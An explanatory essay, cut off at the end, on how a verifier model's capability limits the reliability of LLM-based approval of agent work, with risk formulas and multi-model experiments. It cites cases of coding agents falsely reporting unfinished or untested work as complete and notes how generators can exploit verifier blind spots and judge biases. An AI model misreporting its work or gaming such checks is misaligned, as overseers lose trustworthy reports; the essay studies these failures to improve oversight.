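# How verifier model capability limits the reliability of LLM-based approval decisions

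## What it means for a language model to approve work

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers use language models to build agents, which edit files, run commands and operate other software over many steps, usually without a person watching each step. Increasingly, a second language model decides whether the result is acceptable. It reads part of what the agent did and returns a verdict, such as that the code change is sound, the task is finished, the evidence supports the claim, or the command may run. The generator is the model or agent whose work is judged, and the verifier is the language model that judges it. An approval is a verdict that lets the work count as done, or the action run, without further review.

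Ordinary products already use verifiers of this kind. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a finishing condition with the `/goal` command. After each turn, a small, fast model decides whether the condition holds, and the agent stops if the model answers yes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an automated reviewer that reads every proposed code change at OpenAI. Nobody has to check the work again after an approval, so a mistaken approval tends to surface later and somewhere else.

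### Twelve places, eight updates

Suppose a shop's program has a function that sends receipts, and calls it in twelve places. The function now also needs the customer's language, so all twelve calls have to change. The programming language raises an error for a missing value only when the call runs. A developer, who has not counted the calls, asks an agent to update every one and test the result. The agent updates eight. It runs the existing tests, which exercise five of those eight and none of the four it did not update, and they pass. The agent then reports, "I updated every call to the receipt function and tested the changes."

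Suppose first that the verifier sees only the request and this report. An agent that had finished the job would have written the same sentence, so even a highly capable verifier couldn't tell whether the job was finished. At best, it could catch a report that contradicts itself.

The /goal verifier sees more because it reads the whole conversation, including any command output. It calls no tools, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. One suggested use is moving code to a new interface "until every call site compiles and tests pass", which is similar to the receipt job. If the agent's search had listed twelve calls, a careful verifier could count the edits and find four missing. If the agent had searched only one folder, any calls outside it would be missing from both the work and the conversation.

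If the verifier instead receives the changed files as a diff (the lines that the agent removed and added), it can judge whether the eight edits are correct, and they are. But the diff doesn't show an edit that the agent should have made and didn't. Trębacz and colleagues write that most earlier attempts at automated review supplied a diff and perhaps some surrounding code, which is fast but often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the program. When they gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository (all the program's files) and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

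A verifier with access to the repository can search for the function's name, find twelve calls and see that four still use the old form. This search finds every missed update unless the program also calls the function by another name. Reading the code alone will not show whether the updated calls work.

To see an error, the verifier has to run one of the four neglected calls, and it first has to identify that check. Rerunning the existing tests isn't enough, because they pass again just as they did for the agent. Anthropic's *hooks guide*, which covers automatic checks that users can attach to Claude Code, distinguishes a script with fixed rules, a single model call that judges only the data given to it, and an agent that can inspect files and run commands. It recommends the agent when the check depends on the actual state of the code, but labels that option experimental and prefers scripts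 for production use.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these differences of view into rules. Its system distinguishes record evidence, which comes from the agent's logged commands, from world evidence, which comes from checking the delivered files. Record evidence can never settle a requirement about the delivered state, and a final result supported only by record evidence stays "unverified". The component that lists the task's requirements is given the task and some data about the starting state, but never the agent's account of its work. Otherwise an agent could shrink its goal to "the provided tests pass", which is more or less what the receipt agent did. The system still depends on a model to interpret the task and pick the checks, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement can lead to a wrong certificate.

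### Unsupported work and incomplete work

Approving the receipt job would hide two separate faults. The work is incomplete because four of the requested updates are missing. The claim that the changes were tested is also unsupported, because no test run covers three of the eight updated calls.

Either fault can occur without the other. If the agent had updated all twelve calls and tested five, the work would be complete but the claim would still be unsupported. If it had written "eight updated, four left", the report would be honest but the work would be incomplete, and the verifier would be right to refuse approval. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also separates the state of a task from the accuracy of the report on it. The paper points out that a gap in the evidence does not by itself make a claim false, so the three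 untested updates may still work.

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one case, a user had reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist. It had made the edit, but the routine discarded every instruction it received because each began with a comment, so the user saw the same errors after a restart.

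*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a session that is closer to the receipt case. The developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that 10 of 10 items were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, they got an error about a missing database column.

Incomplete work is harder to catch when the report contains no false statements. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to process. They used the logs to determine which files each agent had opened, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared. Even by this lenient measure, the agents left files unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language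 model classified the reports from those incomplete reviews. In about 53%, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, in 27% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth it admitted the gap. A verifier that checks a report sentence by sentence could refute the explicit claims if it had the logs. But it could approve the reports that don't mention the gap without finding a false statement, and would notice the omission only by starting from the request and checking what was missing.

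Some researchers score the work and the report separately. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) gives agents in simulated environments one score for whether they changed the environment correctly and another for whether their closing report was right. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls the worst combination, failed work reported as a success, "false success". For example, an airline agent tells a customer about a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) also distinguishes passing the specified checks from behaving correctly in general. It treats the result of a check that crashed before reaching its target as "unknown", which cannot support a claim of completion.

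### Before an action runs and after work is done

A verifier can also approve individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that evaluates riskier steps, such as shell commands, before they execute, in place of a person clicking "approve". This verifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the verifier into a bad decision. Several subscription plans now use this arrangement by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's counterpart, in which a separate agent decides whether to approve requests to act outside the sandbox, the walled-off area where the coding agent may work freely.

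An action is good if the user authorized it and it does no serious harm, which is a different standard from whether the finished work does what the user asked. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the verifier, since people can review them later in the version history, so the receipt agent's eight edits would go unchecked. A verifier of actions also couldn't catch the four missing edits, because it checks only what an agent proposes and the agent never proposed them.

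A refusal prevents an action only if it comes before the action. According to Anthropic's hooks guide, a check that fires after a tool has run cannot undo the effect. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, make the same point about simulated customer service: a verifier that rejects an episode at the end may leave refunds and cancellations in place. Rejecting the receipt job late does less harm, at least if the shop has not yet put the code into use.

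### Error rates and the words for them

To measure a verifier, researchers need ground truth, a record of whether the work was good that does not depend on the verifier's output. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that the verifier approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects. The base rate is the share of submitted work that is bad. Residual risk is the share of approved work that is bad, which is the risk someone takes by relying on an approval. It depends on the base rate and both error rates.

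Zhang and colleagues report counts that illustrate all four quantities. Of 229 simulated retail episodes, 137 were bad according to the final database state, a base rate of 60%. The verifier rejected 83 of the bad episodes and 16 of the 92 good ones, so its false rejection rate was 17% and its false acceptance rate was at most 39%. Roughly four in ten of the episodes that got through were still bad. The paper's "false-pass rate" of 20.96% is much lower than 39%, mostly because it divides by all 229 episodes rather than only the bad ones.

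Rubber-stamping means approving bad work about as readily as good work, so that an approval carries little information. Showing that a verifier does this requires checking how often it approves bad work, because a high overall approval rate is not proof. OpenAI's action reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, but a perfect verifier would do the same if 99% of those requests were harmless.

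Sources disagree on whether approving something bad is a "false positive" or a "false negative", because they count different things as positive. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tests models as checkers of problem solutions, counts a verdict of "correct" as positive, so it calls an accepted wrong answer a "false positive". Anthropic's account of auto mode counts a detected danger as positive, so it calls a missed dangerous action a "false negative". OpenAI instead reports "recall", the share of bad actions that its reviewer denies, so the error rate is the share it approves. The terms don't divide neatly by field either, since *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which concerns proofs in economic theory, uses "false negative" for a flaw that the verifier missed. From here on, "false acceptance" means approved bad work, whichever term the source uses.

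Some verifiers return a score instead of a yes or no. Studies of these verifiers often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the verifier scores a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Many systems pair the verifier with mechanical checks, or use those alone. Mechanical checks apply fixed rules and give the same result on the same input. Examples are tests, schemas (specifications of the form data must take), database queries and proof checkers. Their errors come from their rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 answers to mathematics problems. The checker accepted no wrong answers but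 rejected 52 right ones, while the language model accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones. In one case, a right answer of 0.028672 was rejected because the rule required the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. The receipt program's tests make the opposite error, accepting faulty work because nobody wrote a test for the four neglected calls.

The model that does the checking also varies. In self-verification, a model judges its own work. The retail experiment used this setup, with a verifier that read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. Cross-family verification uses a model from a different developer's line. Lu and colleagues define a family more narrowly, counting a model before and after its later training as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs share a developer.

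Verifier capability is how well the verifier can do the task it is judging. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures it by having the verifier attempt each problem 64 times and taking the share of correct answers. For the receipt job, it would be how often the verifier would find and correctly update all twelve calls if it did the task itself. A model that usually finds only eight may well search the repository just as incompletely when it checks another agent's work. Even a model that reliably finds all twelve needs access to the repository to check that work.

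## Theory: how a verifier's errors become approved bad work

The same verifier can leave very different residual risks, depending on how much bad work reaches it.

### From error rates to residual risk

Call the base rate p, the false acceptance rate a, and the share of good work that the verifier accepts t. Of everything submitted, a share p·a is bad and wins approval, and a share (1 − p)·t is good and wins approval. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the residual risk:

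residual risk = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·t)

The inputs in the table are illustrative. Each row follows 10,000 pieces of work past a verifier that accepts 95% of good work.

| Base rate | False acceptance rate | Bad work approved | Good work approved | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 640 | 7,600 | 7.8% |
| 20% | 83% | 1,660 | 7,600 | 17.9% |
| 10% | 83% | 830 | 8,550 | 8.8% |
| 5% | 83% | 415 | 9,025 | 4.4% |

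At a base rate of 20%, a verifier that approves 32% of bad work removes well over half of the risk, while one that approves 83% removes about a tenth. In the last row, a stronger generator lowers the base rate to 5%. The approved work in that row is the best in the table, mostly because of the generator. The verifier only reduces the risk from 5% to 4.4%, and it rejects 475 good pieces of work while catching 85 bad ones.

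A better generator can raise the residual risk if its remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a team starts with a base rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 32%. It then switches to a generator that makes half as many mistakes, but subtler ones, so the same verifier approves 83% of them. Residual risk rises from 7.8% to 8.8%. We can only learn from experiments how often this happens with real generators.

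*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same result from the odds form of Bayes' rule, which makes the verifier's contribution easier to see. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 that a piece of work is bad. An approval multiplies those odds by a/t, whatever the base rate. With the table's figures, the multiplier is about 0.34 for the better verifier and 0.87 for the worse one. If a equals t, the multiplier is 1 and the approval carries no information, so the verifier is only rubber-stamping. This is true of a verifier that approves 99% of both good and bad work, and also of one that rejects 90% of all work at random, even though it would look strict.

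The formula also gives the false acceptance rate needed to reach a target residual risk. With t still at 0.95, keeping residual risk to 1% requires a false acceptance rate below 4% when the base rate is 20%, but allows one of up to 18% when the base rate is 5%.

A team can usually make its verifier stricter, but the same setting changes both error rates. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a verifier that judges each mathematical solution 64 times and scores it by the share of rejections. Raising the score at which a solution fails approves more valid solutions but also more invalid ones. Because only the ratio a/t matters to the risk, a stricter setting helps only if it cuts the approval of bad work by a larger proportion than the approval of good work. Halving both would leave the risk unchanged and reject half of the good work that was previously approved.

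### Trying again after a rejection

Agents often get another try when a verifier rejects their work. The effect of retrying depends on whether they resubmit the same work or redo it.

If a verifier approves 17% of bad work and an agent can submit the same bad work up to five times, the work has a 61% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.83⁵), assuming each verdict is independent. With a base rate of 20% and t at 0.95, allowing five tries raises residual risk from 4.3% to 13%. With unlimited tries, everything eventually passes and the risk returns to the 20% base rate.

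*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the other case, in which the generator makes a new, independent attempt after each rejection. Retrying then uses more model calls, but the probability that the accepted attempt is bad stays the same however many rejections came before it. In long tasks, the risk grows with the number of steps, because an undetected error at one step spoils everything after it. If each approved step is bad with probability q, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At 7.8% per step, a ten-step chain fails about 55% of the time.

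Zhao and colleagues' result about retries assumes a fixed chance of success on each attempt. When tasks vary in difficulty, retries do make the approved work worse, because hard tasks need more of them. Suppose a generator cannot do one task in ten at all. Given enough retries, each of those tasks will still end in a wrong approval. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on programming problems, using the models of the time. Their verifier was a benchmark's ordinary tests, and a larger hidden set of tests served as ground truth. When they applied a penalty for each wrong solution that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For some weak models it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

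### Errors that verifiers share

The 61% figure assumes that repeated verdicts on the same work are independent, but they are not, because the same model reads the same text with the same gaps in its knowledge. In the receipt job, a verifier that receives only the diff cannot see the four neglected calls, however many times it reads the diff. An average false acceptance rate of 17% could mean that each bad item has a 17% chance of passing on every try, or that the verifier always approves one particular 17% of bad items and always rejects the rest. In the second case, five tries let through the same amount of bad work as one.

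This dependence makes resubmission less dangerous than it looks, but it also weakens the usual remedy of collecting several verdicts and approving only if all are favorable.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives a simple model of the problem. Some bad work falls into a blind spot that all the checkers share, and none of them can detect it. Call the chance of this u. Outside the blind spot, each of n checkers detects a bad item with probability s, independently of the others, and whoever runs the system fixes or rejects everything that a checker flags. The bad work that remains is then

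p·[u + (1 − u)·(1 − s)ⁿ]

Suppose 20% of work is bad, every checker has the same blind spot covering 10% of the bad work, and each checker independently detects 70% of the other bad work. With one checker, 7.4% of all work is bad and undetected. With three, the figure is 2.5%. Adding more checkers can't reduce it below 2%, because they all miss the bad work in the blind spot (0.2 × 0.1).

These figures are shares of all submitted work, whereas residual risk is the share of approved work that is bad. To convert one to the other, we need to know how much good work the checkers reject. If each checker also flags 5% of good work at random, and all flagged work is rejected, 3.5% of the work approved by three checkers is bad. With twenty checkers, the share is back up to 6.5%, because each added checker removes more good work while the errors in the blind spot still pass.

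A team that needs a lower floor has to shrink the blind spot. Gutiérrez recommends new sources of evidence, tools, human expertise or formal checks. Adding another model may not be enough, because using a second model does not by itself establish independence, as İşcan (2026) notes in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*. Another developer's model has the same blind spot if it reads the same eight-edit diff. Changing models makes more sense when the shared weakness is in the model rather than in what it is shown. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, advises combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly.

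*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) lets the false acceptance rate vary from item to item instead of dividing errors sharply into detectable and undetectable ones. In the main example, half of the work is bad. The verifier never rejects good work and approves 30% of bad work on average, and two verdicts on the same bad item have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of the work approved five times in a row would be bad. With the correlation, 4.7% is bad, about twenty times as much.

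The gap arises because the 30% of bad items that pass the first check are mostly the ones this verifier tends to miss. Each later check therefore passes a larger share of the bad items that reach it, with the second passing 51% and the fifth 74%. Han cites a panel of nine frontier judges whose votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. In the resubmission example, the same correlation reduces the amount of bad work approved. Under Han's model, five tries would get about 42% of the bad work through instead of 61%.

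Han also finds that extra checks can make approvals less reliable when some good work is hard to recognize. In one example, the verifier approves 67% of good work and 30% of bad work on average, so a single check helps. The share of approved work that is good peaks at 79% with five checks and drops to 62% with twenty.

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have copies of one model vote on each answer, and the generator makes a fresh attempt if too few approve. In their first task, a user insists on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 cases. The voters approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones.

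Watts and Sokol estimate the residual risk in two ways. The simpler method uses those two averages in the formula for residual risk, adjusted for the number of votes required. The more careful method gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, because the wrong answers that voters tend to approve will be overrepresented among the approved answers. Under the more careful method, each tenfold cut in risk takes about as many resources as producing 9.9 unchecked answers, compared with 3.8 under the simpler one.

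They then ran the scheme with six voters and a threshold of four. For the mathematics task, the estimates were 15.5% and 17.2%, and 15.6% of the 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. For a second task, about keeping a password secret, the estimates were 2.2% and 4.2%, and the measured rate was 3.2%. The formula predicted risks of this size fairly well.

Watts and Sokol also extrapolate much further, to one failure in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer for the mathematics task. This assumes that some good answer wins approval more often than every bad one, and so that no serious blind spot exists. The condition held in their samples of 100 and 50 answers, but they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee it with so many possible answers. A single bad answer that the voters always approve would break the extrapolation, even if the generator produced it only once in a thousand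 attempts.

### When checking is easier than doing

If checking were always much easier than doing, a weak verifier could keep up with a far stronger generator. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that many tasks have this asymmetry. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Building a large website takes a team of engineers years, but any user can quickly tell whether it works.

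Wei also lists tasks where the advantage disappears. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing it takes only a sentence. An answer key or a thorough set of tests can make a slow check fast, but someone has to produce them beforehand.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) separates two reasons why checking an answer might be easier than producing one. The first is that recognition can be easier than recall. People often recognize a name they could not have remembered unprompted, and a language model may likewise confirm a fact it would have failed to produce. The second reason is computational and comes from the P versus NP problem. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions come with a short certificate, meaning evidence that a verifier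 can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But the class contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we can't use the conjecture to determine whether a given code change or research report is easy to check.

Completeness is a common case with no short certificate. In the receipt job, one neglected call proves that the work is unfinished, but the verifier has to go through the whole program to establish that it is finished. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in answer keys written by language models. A reviewer can see and challenge a wrong entry on the page, but has to compile the list again to find a missing one. In the paper's tests, models noticed planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

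Chen and colleagues also found a partial workaround. When a compact rule defined the list, the same models could write that rule as a program almost perfectly, even though they listed the entries badly. A search for the function's name is such a rule, so the receipt job is much easier to check. A request such as "cover all the important risks" has no such rule.

Other errors are hard to check because spotting them takes the same expertise as avoiding them. Gutiérrez contrasts them with errors that break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source. In the earlier case of the missing database tables, a model that doesn't know how the routine treats comments could write the faulty code or approve it. On work like this, the false acceptance rate should depend heavily on verifier capability.

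One reply is that whoever commissions the work can insist on work that is easy to check. For example, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop, but a client can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Similarly, the developer in the receipt job could require a list of all calls from a search of the whole repository, with a test result beside each one. A flaw is also usually easier to confirm than to find, so a second model can look for flaws and the verifier can judge only the ones that model reports.

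I think this reply is right about a good deal of ordinary work, but it has a price.

A verifier that rejects all work that is hard to check will also reject good work. A second model's report of no flaws is weak evidence unless that model would probably have found a flaw if the work had one.

### A bound that holds against every author

The false acceptance rate is an average over some collection of bad work, so its accuracy for a given generator depends on how closely that collection matches the bad work the generator submits. Suppose a verifier approves 2% of the bad work in a test set because 2% of the set contains one kind of flaw that it never detects. A generator that makes only that kind of mistake will get all of its bad work approved. This can happen without intent, because retrying until something passes favors work with flaws the verifier misses, and so does training that rewards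 approval.

Theoretical computer science has a stricter standard, called soundness. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions before deciding. The proof is sound if the verifier accepts a false claim with at most some small, fixed probability, whatever strategy the prover uses. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply this standard to a person who reviews a language model's argument. They note that model judges agree well with people on average but favor answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A prover could exploit these biases, so the paper's protocol allows a model as the verifier only if its probability of accepting a false claim has a limit that holds for every prover.

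Such a limit can come from the structure of the task. The main example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organizer writes out all J requirements in advance, draws one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has any conflict, it fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

The same method would work on the receipt job. With a complete list of the twelve calls, a random draw hits one of the four neglected calls a third of the time. But the guarantee must also cover a job with only one neglected call, where the chance of finding it is 1/12 per draw. Holding the chance of a wrong approval to 5% would therefore take 35 draws that find no neglected call, while checking all twelve calls would settle the question. Random checks are much more useful when each one is likely to expose any error. Freivalds'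 test, another of the paper's examples, checks a matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector. A wrong product fails at least half the time, so five passes leave at most about a 3% chance of accepting it.

The guarantee for the receipt job also depends on the list being complete. A draw can't select a call that the list leaves out, so the problem with omissions applies here too. Mistakes in the checks weaken the guarantee further, and each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

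### Where the rates come from

Theory cannot supply the actual rates. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assume limits on false acceptance that must be justified for each application, and Gutiérrez leaves detection rates and blind spots to be estimated in each system. Han proposes measuring the dependence between verdicts by collecting bad work from the generator in question and getting at least two verdicts on each item. Two are enough to estimate the correlation, but identifying a blind spot takes many more. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per item could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, while fifty could. Han has tested the method only on synthetic data.

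Even a carefully measured error rate may not hold on new tasks. İşcan tested a rule-based gate that decides whether to release sensor settings proposed by a small language model. None of the 83 settings released in the main experiment was wrong. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3.5%, at 95% confidence and assuming the cases are independent and equally likely to be wrong. On later tasks outside that benchmark, one of 146 released settings was wrong. This is well within the 3.5% limit, but it shows that the first result did not mean zero risk.

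## Experiments that vary the strength of verifier and generator

A verifier's false acceptance rate depends on how capable it is and on which model's work it judges. Researchers measure both effects by having many models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions.

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, each as both generator and verifier. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text. Zhou and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

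Every model then judged answers from all 15 models, including its own. For each problem and generator, Zhou and colleagues picked eight answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifier saw the problem and the whole solution but no answer key, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Because the researchers fixed this mix, the results are error rates and don't directly measure residual risk.

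### Why verifiers reject good work

The harder the problem, the more right answers the verifiers rejected. How often they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the false rejections to how verifiers often check answers, which is by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. If the verifier's own solution is wrong, it can reject a correct answer. To test this explanation, they had another model read a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained an error in the verifier's own solution, which leaves more than half unexplained.

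On multiple-choice questions, a verifier that approves only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever the generator chose the same option, which happens about half the time. If half the answers it judges are right, only about a quarter of its verdicts are correct. Verifiers scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had three options.

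A verifier can wrongly reject almost every correct solution it checks. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 as a verifier on puzzles whose solutions a short program can check with certainty. In graph coloring, where no two linked points of a network may have the same color, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colorings. It also rejected 100 of 103 valid plans in a block-stacking puzzle with disguised wording, but only 24 of 155 when the wording was ordinary.

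GPT-4 rejected nearly all the colorings, whether or not they were valid. It accepted 6.5% of the invalid ones and only about 4% of the valid ones. Of the 30 colorings it approved, 25 (83%) were invalid, compared with 76% of all the colorings it saw. These numbers are too small to show that approved colorings were more likely to be invalid, but approval was clearly no use as evidence that a coloring was valid.

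Stechly and colleagues also let GPT-4 revise its own solutions for up to 15 rounds, stopping when it approved one. Its success rate on graph coloring fell from 16% to 2% because it kept rejecting valid colorings. On ordinary block stacking, where it rejected less valid work, the rate rose from 40% to 55%. When a program checked the solutions instead, the rates were 38% on graph coloring and 60% on block stacking, even when GPT-4 was told only that its last attempt was wrong. GPT-4 couldn't reliably check colorings, even though graph coloring is a standard example of a problem where checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

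### Why errors by strong generators get through

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each generator. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false acceptance rates were therefore 32% and 83%, the two rates in the earlier table of residual risks. Verdicts on right answers changed much less, and verifiers accepted slightly more of them from stronger generators.

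A team that switches generators therefore has to measure its verifier's false acceptance rate again.

Weak generators often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop before giving a final answer. A strong generator is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, which produces a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had a model look for surface errors in wrong answers from all 15 generators, and found fewer in those from more capable generators. This is consistent with the lack of surface errors misleading the verifiers, but doesn't prove it.

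In these experiments, the harder-to-catch errors of better generators usually only shrank their lead, though in theory such errors could make a better generator's approved work worse than a weaker one's. On mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate among the answers that GPT-4o approved. Over the full problem sets, verification closed 30% to 50% of the accuracy gap for most pairs of generators.

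The 83% figure may be partly due to similarities between the two Qwen models, because Alibaba developed both. But nearly all the verifiers, including those from other developers, missed more errors from stronger generators, so such similarities can't fully explain the figure.

### What a more capable verifier adds

Zhou and colleagues measured verification by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%. Averaged over all problems, the models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. When the problems were divided by difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear only for those of medium difficulty.

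On medium problems, which models solved 40% to 50% of the time, each gain in solving ability came with a similar gain in verification. On hard mathematics problems, verification leveled off at about 65% after some early gains, and in the other two subjects it hardly improved. For example, on problems with a success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but as verifiers both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that even the best of their models couldn't handle these problems well enough to judge other models' solutions.

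On easy problems, verification improved steadily until a model could solve about 90% of them. Beyond that threshold, small gains in solving came with large gains in verification. On the very easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points. When two models can both solve a problem, their solving scores don't show which of them will notice a subtle flaw in another model's solution, so a team choosing between them has to test them as verifiers.

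The same data show when a cheap verifier can replace an expensive one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the small Qwen2.5-7B by how much each raised the share of right answers among those it approved. The two came out about equal in three situations:

- On the easiest problems, both recognized right answers reliably, and there were few wrong ones to remove.
- On the hardest problems, neither could judge the answers well.
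- With strong generators, both missed most of the errors.

In all three, verification added at most about ten percentage points, and often less. If a cheap verifier matches an expensive one in a trial, it may be because neither improves much on the unfiltered work, so the trial should include that work as a comparison.

Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These models also rejected more correct answers on hard problems and missed more errors from strong generators. Unlike the ordinary models, they caught more errors as the problems became easier.

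### Models that check their own kind

Lu and colleagues studied how much it matters whether the verifier and the generator are related. They tested 37 models on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In this report's terms, it is the base rate minus the residual risk. In the earlier table, with a base rate of 20%, the better verifier has a gain of 12.2 percentage points and the worse one 2.1.

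In a test of verifier gain on 144 pairs of models, the generator tried again, up to ten times, until the verifier approved an answer. Pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more.

Models gained the least from checking their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from this than weaker ones. Checking answers from other models in the same family helped slightly more, and checking answers from other families helped most. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family than weaker solvers did, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

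A verifier can be highly accurate without improving on the generator's results. A model that solves 90% of its problems and approves all of its own answers gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, but its verifier gain is zero.

Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that the more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other. A plausible reason strong solvers are too generous to work like their own is that they tend to re-solve the problem when verifying. A verifier that reasons like the generator is likely to make the same mistake, arrive at the same wrong answer and take the match as confirmation. The evidence is a correlation, however, because nobody made two models more alike to test the effect.

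Lu and colleagues also suggest that strong models have less to gain from self-verification because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. An error that remains after this first check is probably one the model is bad at noticing.

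Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' average success rate by 35.4 percentage points and widened the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification. After the training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became more useful for verifying answers from other model families.

Gains were also larger in mathematics, logic and Sudoku than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication was also among the harder tasks to verify, even though Freivalds' test offers a quick check to a verifier that uses it.

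These results favor a verifier from another family, but the advantage depends on the families making different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. The correction for chance matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. Using this measure, the paper finds that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as capability increases.

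If that trend continues, switching to another developer's model will provide less independence than it used to, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that verifiers miss in common. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' findings, because a verifier from another family can be the best choice available and still be less independent than earlier ones were.

### Frontier proofs, step by step

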